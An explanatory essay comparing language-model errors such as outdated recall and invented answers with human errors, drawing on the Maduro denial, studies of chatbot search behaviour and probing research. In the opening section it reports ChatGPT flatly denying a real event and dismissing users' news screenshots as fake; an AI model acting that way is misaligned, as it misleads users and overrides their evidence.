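# Language-model errors and human reasoning errors: what comparing them does and does not show

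## How a language model comes to state an outdated fact

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Some of their mistakes resemble human ones. For example, a chatbot may name an official who left office months ago, get the current year wrong, or give the wrong answer to a puzzle that also misleads students in psychology experiments. Researchers compare these errors with human ones to learn how the models work and what they learned in training. Outdated recall means giving an answer that was once true but no longer is. It is a convenient starting point because an outsider can follow most of the steps that lead to it.

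### A denial on 3 January 2026

On 3 January 2026, United States forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots a question that assumed both the invasion and the capture had happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both events, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and talk of sanctions or criminal charges that people mistake for military action, according to Barrett's account, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

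Perplexity, which advertises real-time web content, also rejected the premise of the question. It replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and attributed any claims to the contrary to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. ChatGPT gave other users the same denial. According to *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV, some of them tried to prove it wrong with screenshots of the news, and the chatbot called the screenshots fake.

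Only part of ChatGPT's reply was outdated recall. Its claim that Maduro was free and in office had been true until that morning, but its claim that the headlines were misleading had never been true. Its denial that the raid took place is harder to classify. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data contained little or nothing from after that month. Nobody could tell from text written in 2024 whether the raid took place. The cutoff therefore explains why the model lacked information about the raid, but not why it answered with a flat "no" instead of "I have no information about this."

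### From training text to a reply

A language model learns most of what it can state about the world in pre-training, the first stage of training, when the developer feeds it a very large collection of documents. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable next time. After training on thousands of sentences about Venezuelan politics, the model assigns "Maduro" a probability close to 1 after the words "the president of Venezuela, Nicolás". The model holds the fact only in this sense. Its weights contain no dated entry for the presidency that an engineer could delete when the president changes.

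How often a fact appears in the training data also matters. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of false answers and their causes, notes that models lean towards whatever the training data over-represent and do worse with what appears there rarely. Maduro took office in 2013, so more than a decade of text names him as president, while only a few documents name a new office-holder in the first days after any change. A model can therefore give the old answer even when its training data include the new one.

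A model's weights stay fixed after training, and nothing a user types changes them. Companies rarely make major updates to a model, so each one has a knowledge cutoff that holds until the next release. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating the cutoff from the outside, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different training stages used data of different ages. It also found that a model may state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after its training period. Because stored facts go out of date, *Search From the Start* (2026) changes pre-training itself, training a model from the beginning to fill gaps in its knowledge by searching.

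After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train it on example dialogues and reward the replies they prefer, until it answers as an assistant would. This stage affects outdated recall in two ways. The dialogues contain facts that can also become outdated. The rewards influence whether the assistant responds to a question about an unknown event by denying it, guessing or admitting that it doesn't know, which is one of several reasons a wrong answer can sound confident.

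The company running a chatbot places a text called the system prompt before the user's message, and users normally do not see it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the one for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. This prompt gives the current date and lists January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. The model is to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the present. On current matters, such as who holds an elected office, it is to give its latest information and add that this may be out of date.

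Such instructions correct specific errors. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line the model's answers would deny this, because its training data stopped too early and also contained Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The line was dropped in version 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, through which programmers call the model directly, and for current models Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. A model can also reject the date it is given, as Google's Gemini 3 once did.

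Web search adds a last step, in which the model issues a query and software runs it and adds the results to the conversation as text. The weights do not change, so the reply can draw on both the associations fixed in training and the fetched text, which may conflict. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to treating a model's incomplete picture as a simple function of its training cutoff.

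It helps to ask whether a particular chatbot relies on its weights alone or also retrieves current text, and how people check its answers.

### When search does not run, or does not prevail

Marcus blames the Maduro denial on the frozen model. He writes that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past", and he suspects that OpenAI's staff had patched the answer by hand, because the problem was gone when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later. The Tow Center also got the right answer, with news from the web, when it put Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live search takes computing power and time, and companies use automated routing to decide which questions warrant it, but they do not disclose how the routing works.

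Neither side could inspect how the product worked, and by 5 January there was far more coverage of the raid online, so the later success does not prove that a search would have corrected the answer on the day. Still, the Tow Center has the stronger argument. Every chatbot in Barrett's test ran on a model whose training had ended before the raid, and two of them got the news right. Perplexity's spokesperson also told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", an explanation unrelated to training data. CJR takes the flag to mean that the system used fewer resources on the answer.

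To test whether chatbots search when they should, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions about news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025. As far as they could tell, these dates were later than the training data of all five commercial models in the study. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the questions, and Mistral Small on only 20%. When a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98 to 99% of the time. Without a cue, they searched 82% and 77% of the time, respectively. A question like "Who runs this company?" has no such cue, although its answer can change from one day to the next. The study is preliminary, with one run per question, and the models did not all receive the same instructions, so the contrast between cued and uncued questions within a model is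 more informative than the ranking of the products.

A model can also state an outdated fact after running a search. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the cutoffs of the models they tested. In one trial, they told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that he was, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

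Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it, excluding those it declined to answer. But in its ordinary web setting, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and worked from the short extracts in the result list. Across seven model configurations that all received the same search results, answers from extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. These figures show an association, since the models chose which pages to open. A further trial gives stronger evidence of causation. Gemma-4-31b, an open model from Google, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the relevant page, and none when the researchers pasted that page into the prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

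A language model computes each piece of text in a series of layers, and Walters and colleagues estimated at every layer how strongly the model favoured a footballer's old club or his new one. When qwen3-8b failed, it favoured the new club for some layers, then switched to the old one in the final layers. Gemma-4-31b favoured the old club throughout. The prompts also contained a line asserting the old club, so the measurements cannot show how much of the failure to follow the new page was due to that line and how much to knowledge stored in the model's weights.

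Chatbots still sometimes state outdated facts, even when they can search the web. Amanda Caswell tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* in September 2026 and found outdated answers. Her test was small and informal, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a larger test for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

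### Bias, ignorance, slips and memory disorders

People also state outdated facts, for several reasons. Psychologists define a cognitive bias as a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm of logic, probability or consistent choice, so a wrong answer is not necessarily evidence of one. The modern study of these biases goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who proposed in the early 1970s that people judge uncertain matters using shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work well but err in predictable directions.

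One of their experiments, published in *Science* in 1974, illustrates the definition. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. The norm here is that an irrelevant number should not affect an estimate. The bias appears only in the difference between the groups, because any one person's wrong answer may come from not knowing the percentage.

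Ignorance can lead to an outdated answer without any faulty judgement. A sailor who names the former prime minister after a month without news has reasoned well from old information, and will normally change the answer on hearing the news. A slip is a failure to carry out an intention. Someone who writes the old year on a form in January knows the new one and corrects the mistake on noticing it. In a memory disorder, injury or illness has damaged the ability to form or retrieve memories. A patient with severe anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form lasting new memories, may name a president from decades ago, hear the correction, and give the old name again an hour later.

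The Maduro denial fits none of these neatly. Its origin resembles ignorance, since the training data ended before the event, but the sailor would not usually call a newspaper a forgery. It can also be compared to amnesia, because the model's weights are fixed and a correction lasts only as long as its text remains available to the model, but there has been no injury and the system works as its makers built it. The PayPal answer somewhat resembles a slip, since the right information was one click away, but a slip requires an intention that the output failed to carry out, and nobody has shown how to establish that for a chatbot.

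The errors could still count as bias under two conditions. Someone would have to state a norm, for instance that a current and reliable page should outweigh an older association for facts that change. The errors would also have to lean towards the old value across many cases. A model that agreed with every claim would endorse outdated ones too, without favouring old information, so Walters and colleagues pair each outdated claim with its up-to-date counterpart.

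A resemblance between a chatbot's denial and a person's therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether the errors are alike, and if so, whether in the wrong answer, the circumstances that bring it on, or the process that produces it. The second is what any likeness would show about training, since a model learns from text full of human mistakes but might also arrive at the same mistake independently. The third is what experiment on people and models could distinguish these possibilities.

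## What it means to say that two errors are alike

Someone who says that a chatbot makes "human" mistakes could be making any of four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Same answer: the model and a person give the same wrong answer to a question.
- Same pattern: they are right and wrong on the same questions, and this continues to hold as the questions or the circumstances change.
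- Same mechanism: the same kind of process produces the error in both.
- Same origin: the error has a common source, for instance because the model learned it from text written by people who made it.

### Four pupils and a subtraction

Suppose a teacher asks her class for 52 − 17. The answer is 35, but Anna writes 45. In each column she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, so she gets 7 − 2 = 5 and then 5 − 1 = 4.

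Anna and Ben both answer 45 to 52 − 17, but Ben does so only because he misread 17 as 7. On the next problem, 54 − 17, he reads the numbers correctly and gets 37, while Anna gets 43. They share one wrong answer but not a pattern of errors. A single shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of a shared pattern when more wrong answers were possible. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

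Clara gives the same answer as Anna to every problem. Both get 58 − 17 right, because it needs no borrowing, and both write 43 for 54 − 17. But Clara looks up each pair of digits on a printed card, which lists the difference between them regardless of order, instead of calculating. The teacher couldn't discover this by marking their tests. She would have to watch them work or take away the card.

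Dan uses the same method as Anna, so their errors have the same mechanism. But Anna learned the method from a faulty worksheet, while Dan made it up after hearing that you can't take a bigger number from a smaller one. The teacher can't tell this from watching them work and would need to know what each of them had read and heard.

The card also shows that the four claims do not strictly build on one another. If the card's publisher copied it from Anna's worksheet, Clara's errors and Anna's have the same origin but different mechanisms. A language model could be in Clara's position, since it learns from what people wrote but may process that text very differently from how people do.

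### Measuring a shared pattern

To test whether two systems share a pattern of errors, researchers need many questions and a way to discount coincidence. Two good students will both be right most of the time, even if they think about the questions in unrelated ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this using error consistency, which measures how far two systems fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to compare people with image-recognition programs:

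κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that would result if their errors were unrelated. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 70%, they will both be right on 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the questions by chance, and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54. On a test of 200 questions, the results might look like this:

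| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 84 | 36 | 56 | 24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Related errors | 107 | 13 | 33 | 47 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

In the second row, κ is (0.77 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.5, so agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. Perfect agreement is impossible here because the model gets 20 more questions right than the person does. They must differ on at least those 20, which limits agreement to 0.9 and κ to about 0.78. A negative κ means that the two systems fail on the same questions less often than expected by chance.

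Both systems have to answer the same questions, and neither should be close to perfect or guessing. On a short test, κ can differ from zero by chance. To find out by how much, Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments in which the errors were unrelated. When they used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time.

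A high κ can also come from the choice of questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The person and the model each get 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each is then 60% accurate overall, expected agreement is 0.52, observed agreement is 0.765, and κ is about 0.51. κ is this high only because both find the same questions hard, as almost any two systems would if half the questions were about famous people and half about obscure ones. κ would be about zero if it were calculated separately for the easy and the hard questions.

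The formula also ignores which wrong answer each system gave. A fifth pupil, Emil, borrows ten for the units column but forgets to take one from the tens. Like Anna, he gets every problem without borrowing right and every problem with borrowing wrong, so their κ is 1 on a test that contains both kinds. But Anna writes 43 for 54 − 17, while Emil writes 47. They both write 45 for 52 − 17, so a teacher who looked only at that problem, or only at the ticks and crosses, would miss the difference.

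Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, raise the same objection. They propose a variant called CAPA, which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability a model gives each option, instead of only its top choice. Suppose the 200 questions in the table each had four options. Two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time, so expected agreement falls to 0.42 + 0.12/3 = 0.46. CAPA is then 0.57 if the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all 47 questions that both got wrong, and 0.14 if they never did, while error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

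CAPA still counts shared right answers. To isolate the errors, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes only the questions that at least one of two models got wrong and calculates how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the table's second row, at least one system is wrong on 93 questions, so the result could range from 0 to 47 out of 93. The paper also uses other models' answers to estimate how often two models would pick the same wrong option on each question. Some wrong options are popular with nearly everyone, so two systems that both choose one may have nothing special in common.

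None of these scores measures whether the match continues as circumstances change, which is the last part of the "same pattern" claim. To test that, an experimenter has to change something on purpose. If Anna's errors come from borrowing, they should disappear when the teacher replaces 54 − 17 with 58 − 17, which needs no borrowing. Someone who claims that a model has Anna's problem should predict, before running the test, that the same change will make the model's errors disappear.

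### What counts as the same mechanism

Whether two systems have the same mechanism depends on how closely one describes them. A brain and a computer chip are never the same in physical detail, and with a vague enough description any two systems are the same. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of description in his book *Vision* (1982). Boza, in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, reproduces the questions that Marr attached to them:

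- The computational level concerns the problem that the system solves. What is the goal, and why is it appropriate?
- The level of representation and algorithm concerns the procedure. In what form does the system hold its input and output, and what steps lead from one to the other?
- The implementational level concerns the physical realisation, such as neurons or transistors.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* that Marr's levels are three ways of analysing one system, not larger and smaller parts of it.

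"Same mechanism" is a claim about the middle level. Anna and Dan follow the same steps, and Clara follows different ones. The claim does not extend to the physical level, where people and language models obviously differ. "Same answer" and "same pattern" only describe which outputs go with which inputs. They help to identify the problem a system solves, but do not show which procedure it uses. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two methods of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then does the same with each group. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then combines them. Both produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the output which method was used. "Same origin" does not belong on any of Marr's levels, because they describe how a system works and not how it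 came to work that way.

Two systems that give the same answer can also differ at the computational level, because that level includes the goal. In pre-training, the model's task is to predict text, so if most documents containing "52 − 17 =" continued with 45, then 45 would be a good prediction even though it is the wrong answer to the subtraction. Anna was only trying to subtract, so for her 45 is a failure. In post-training, developers may reward the model for correct answers, and by that standard a model that still writes 45 has failed too.

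A low κ is good evidence that two systems use different mechanisms only if the procedure itself causes the errors and both systems have the same information to work with. Geirhos and colleagues go further. They treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for a shared strategy, which implies that two systems with a κ of zero use different strategies. This is too strong when the errors come from chance or missing knowledge. Two pupils who use the same correct method of subtraction but lose concentration at random will make mistakes on different problems, and their κ will be about zero. Two people who remember facts in the same way may also fail on different questions because they have read different books.

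Evidence for a shared mechanism therefore has to come from the procedure as well as the answers. A teacher can look at pupils' written working, time them or take away Clara's card. Researchers can measure a language model's internal computations, as Walters and colleagues did when they followed a footballer's old and new clubs through a model's layers. They can also change those computations and check whether the error changes as predicted. A comparison with people needs an equally detailed account of the human process, which psychologists do not always have.

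### Arguing from one likeness to another

When people lack direct evidence about a model's mechanism, they often argue by analogy that if a certain process causes a mistake in people, a similar process probably causes the same mistake in the model. The philosopher Mary Hesse's division of analogies into three parts is useful for analysing such arguments. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that she illustrated it by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of properties the two share, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as billiard balls having colours when molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of properties that the two may or may not share, because nobody has yet found out.

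A chatbot and the sailor without news both name a former prime minister as the current one. The positive analogy includes the outdated name and the lack of recent information. The negative analogy includes the effect of a correction, which normally lasts for the sailor but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The neutral analogy includes whether the old name interferes with the new one in both cases. The neutral analogy is the most useful for research because it suggests what to test.

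The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* argues that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, though textbooks commonly recommend it, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. In an example it takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Similarly, writing fluent, polite English in the first person makes a chatbot more like a person, but is no reason to think that it subtracts the way people do.

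Hesse's solution was to require a causal connection between the known similarities and the inferred one. According to the encyclopedia, this is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He argued that pointed metal would probably attract lightning, as it did the electrical fluid, and called for an experiment to test this. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but his argument was reasonable because they had always gone together in the laboratory.

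The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions that avoid this problem. First, in the better-known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature, though not necessarily causally. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could exist in the other case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

For language models, the second condition is often harder to meet. People in experiments may make more mistakes towards the end of a session because they are tired. Suppose a model, given a long list of subtractions, also made more mistakes towards the end. The connection between late errors and tiredness is plausible in people, so the argument meets the first condition. But a model has nothing that corresponds to a tired body, and its weights don't change between the first problem and the last. The explanation must be something else,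 perhaps the amount of text the model has to process by then.

An analogy that meets both conditions may still show only that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a synthetic compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then, only morphine was known to do this. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Like the curved tails, a chatbot's human-like mistake can be a good reason to run an experiment.

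### Common descent and convergence

Biologists' long-standing distinction between homology and convergence helps with the question of origin. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, which is why a bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm contain the same main bones. Convergence is similarity that evolved separately, as in the wings of insects and birds. (Biologists also call convergent structures "analogous", a narrower use of the word than Hesse's.) Two structures can be both homologous and convergent. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, since their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, since that ancestor could not fly.

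For a model trained on human text, the counterpart of homology is an error it picked up from that text, as when people wrote 45 and the model learned to write 45. The counterpart of convergence is an error the model would make even if nobody had ever written it down, because the task or the training method leads many kinds of learner to it. Dan arrived at Anna's method in this way, without seeing her worksheet.

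Arbitrary details help to distinguish a copied error from one that arose independently. Suppose Anna's worksheet also contained the misprint 9 − 4 = 6, and a model both reproduced it and took the smaller digit from the larger. Nothing in arithmetic leads to 6, so copying is the most likely explanation for that error. Taking the smaller digit from the larger is much weaker evidence of copying, because that mistake can easily arise without it. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training text contains the error. If the model that never saw the error still makes it, copying cannot be the whole explanation.

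The comparison with biology is limited because a bat inherits genes that build a limb, whereas a model receives only what people wrote, not the thinking that led them to write it. Evidence that a model learned an error from human text is therefore not evidence that it produces the error the way people do. Similarly, Clara could get all of Anna's wrong answers from a card without reasoning as Anna did.

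A model's error can also come from human text without any human having made a mistake. Most of the documents that named Maduro as president were correct when they were written. A model that still names him after he has left office has taken the name from those documents, but it could have learned to favour the more frequent answer even if every document it was trained on had been accurate at the time.

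## Outdated answers, invented answers and human memory for superseded facts

Suppose someone asks four people in April 2026 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG), and all four answer Thomas Tuchel. The club dismissed Tuchel in December 2020 and has had three other coaches since, most recently Luis Enrique. Fiona stopped following football in 2020 and hasn't heard about any of these changes. George heard about every change but still thinks of Tuchel's name first. Hannah has had severe anterograde amnesia since an illness in 2020 and forgets each new coach within minutes. Ian knows nothing about the club and guessed one of the few coaches he had heard of.

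In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) got the same answer from Meta's Llama 2, a language model with public weights. Any of the four people could have given that answer, so we need to examine the model's other answers, its internal computations and its response to new information to find out which of them it resembles.

### Outdated and invented answers

Elbadry and colleagues asked six open models 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned an organisation in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The questions covered 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. Wikidata, a public database, supplied a dated list of holders for each fact, and a program compared every answer with the list. Llama 2 has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, so its possible answers to the question about PSG in 2026 fall into four groups:

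| Answer | Position at the club | Category in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Luis Enrique | Took over in July 2023, after the cutoff | Correct |
| Christophe Galtier | In charge at the cutoff | Obsolete-current |
| Thomas Tuchel | Left before the cutoff | Stale recall |
| Someone who never coached PSG | None | Confabulation |

Galtier and Tuchel would both be outdated answers in the ordinary sense, but the paper's term "stale recall" covers only answers like Tuchel, which were already out of date at the model's cutoff. "Confabulation" here means an answer that was never true, even if it names a real coach. In neurology, the word means a false memory that a patient reports without intending to deceive.

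Most of the errors were inventions. By the paper's counts, the six models gave a total of 2,989 wrong answers about posts that had a new holder since the cutoff. About 72% of these answers matched nobody on the list, 15% named someone who had left before the cutoff and 13% named the person who held the post at the cutoff. These shares are rough, because Llama 2 alone produced two-fifths of the errors and the program counted ambiguous names as inventions. Still, when these models lacked the current name, they usually made one up, as Ian would if asked about a club whose coaches he had never heard of.

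An outdated name and an invented one look alike to a reader, so Elbadry and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, often thousands. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers trained probes to give stale recalls high scores and confabulations low ones, using the numbers at the point where the model began its answer. They then tested the probes on facts they had not used in training.

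They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen stale recall gets a higher score than a randomly chosen confabulation. Ten answers of each kind make 100 pairs, and a probe that ranks 96 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.96. Random guessing would give 0.5. The probes reached between 0.89 and 0.99, depending on the model, with an average of 0.96. The lowest figure, for Qwen 2.5, is also the least certain, because that model produced only 18 stale recalls and the researchers held out just a fifth of the facts for testing.

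A second set of probes was used to detect whether the correct answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff. These probes scored 0.83 to 0.95. Existing methods for detecting false answers averaged only 0.49 to 0.57 on the same task, close to chance. Many of these methods measure a model's uncertainty, for example by its entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words.

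The researchers did not test whether the existing methods can tell outdated answers from invented ones, but their measurements suggest that uncertainty would help. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. The groups overlap, though, and 31% of outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. The methods probably failed to spot changed facts because the models were also often wrong about posts that had not changed hands, which makes a model's uncertainty a poor guide to whether anything has changed.

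### What a probe can detect about later events

Llama 2's weights contain no news from after its training, so they cannot record that Galtier left in July 2023. Yet the second set of probes could often detect from the model's internal numbers that a fact of this kind had changed. The signal must have come from the question or from something the model had learned before the cutoff.

The year in the question is one clue, since a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2015. Elbadry and colleagues noticed this and restricted the test to questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. The year is still a clue in those questions, because a change is also more likely by 2026 than by 2023. The type of post helps too, as football clubs replace their coaches more often than companies change owners. Fiona could use the same clues to guess that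 PSG no longer has the coach she remembers, even though she doesn't know who coaches the club now.

The researchers argue that the probes respond to each model's own knowledge. They asked pairs of models identical questions about posts whose holders had changed between the two models' cutoffs, and scored each model with its own probe. In all twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. Because both models got the same questions, the researchers say, nothing about the questions can explain the difference.

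However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could score the same question differently just by responding to the year or the type of post. One comparison also used 985 of the 3,511 questions, more than a fifth. Unless the researchers trained new probes for this test, many of those questions must have come from the probes' own training data, where the two models had opposite labels. The probes may therefore mainly detect which facts tend to change.

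A signal that a probe can detect may also have no effect on what the model answers. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues estimated a direction in the models' internal numbers that separated stale recalls from correct answers. Removing it changed none of the 300 answers they tested from Llama 2, and between 4% and 9% of answers from three other models. Amplifying it made the outdated name less likely relative to the current one in all five models tested. They conclude that the direction reflects how strongly several possible names compete, rather than whether a fact is outdated. Because they estimated this direction separately from the probes, the experiment does not show whether the models use what the probes detect.

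The paper also compares how outdated and invented names gain strength from layer to layer. The two follow nearly the same pattern, with correlations of 0.81 or more in every model, and the researchers infer that the models retrieve both in the same way. In people, this would be like finding no difference between George's remembering and Ian's guessing. But the comparison leaves out correct answers. If these follow the same pattern too, the similarity only shows how the models produce names in general. All six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and the results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

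### Training data from many dates

Llama 2's answer was already wrong at its cutoff in September 2022, because Tuchel had left almost two years earlier. A lack of later news therefore cannot explain the error. The model may have named him because its training data contain text written at different times.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on an earlier generation of open models in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the version it predicts best. Three models trained on a collection of texts called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. Another model, RedPajama, had an effective cutoff in 2019, even though its training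 data included a copy from March 2023.

The main reason was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of RedPajama's training text. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies with small differences, such as different footnote numbers.

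Comparing two versions of a model called Pythia gives more direct evidence of cause. The Pile's creators had included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. When Pythia's developers removed the repeats and trained the model again, its effective cutoff moved earlier, because the older copies from the web now counted for more. Newer models do not necessarily have such a gap. *LLMLagBench* found a single boundary for Grok 4 in late 2024, where its accuracy fell and its refusals rose at the same time.

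Old text about Tuchel may similarly have outweighed newer text about his successors in Llama 2's training data. Meta has not published those data, so outsiders cannot check this.

A model may also connect the right name with the wrong date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called TimeStress. It contains 2,003 facts that held for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. A model passes one comparison if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability as the answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than as the answer to the same question about 1998. The five most consistent of the 18 models passed between 72% and 83% of the comparisons, so the date influenced their answers. But even the most consistent model passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts.

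That standard is demanding because each fact involved roughly 270 comparisons, and a model had to pass them all. The comparisons used about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates per fact, divided among years, months and days. Among facts for which a model passed at least 95% of the comparisons, 9% of the incorrect dates that it still ranked above a correct one were far outside the correct period, at least three times the period's length from its midpoint. For an eight-year presidency, that is at least 24 years. When one of the five most consistent models passed every comparison for a fact at one level of precision, such as years, it failed at another, such as days, in 38% of cases.

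Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that a human who knew the dates would not typically make such errors. This is plausible, since anyone who knows that Obama was president throughout 2011 can work out that he was president on 15 November that year. But they tested no people, and they compared probabilities, where a small difference may never change the answer a model gives. It would be fairer to ask people and models the same questions and count how many each got wrong.

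### Lapsed knowledge

Fiona's case is common among professionals. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2005). Older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure in 32 of the evaluations and better on every measure in only one. Some of them may have learned the standards taught when they were students and not kept up with later changes. Comparing older with younger doctors cannot prove this, because the two groups also trained differently.

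If a model gave outdated answers only because its knowledge stopped at its stated cutoff, those answers would have been correct at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues counted 850 outdated answers, but 454 of them named someone who had left before then, so the cutoff can explain fewer than half. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a model's knowledge may end at different dates for different subjects, which could account for some of the rest. Doctors' knowledge is uneven in the same way, since a heart specialist may follow every new cardiology trial and still give dietary advice from 1990.

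A doctor also knows roughly how long ago she qualified and can, in principle, allow for what has changed since. Whether a model can do the same depends partly on which year it treats as the current one.

### Corrections that people remember but do not apply

People can keep using an outdated belief after they learn that it is wrong. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet was empty. When the researchers asked about details such as the smoke, many participants still brought up the paint, even though they could recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the reports offered another cause for the fire, such as arson.

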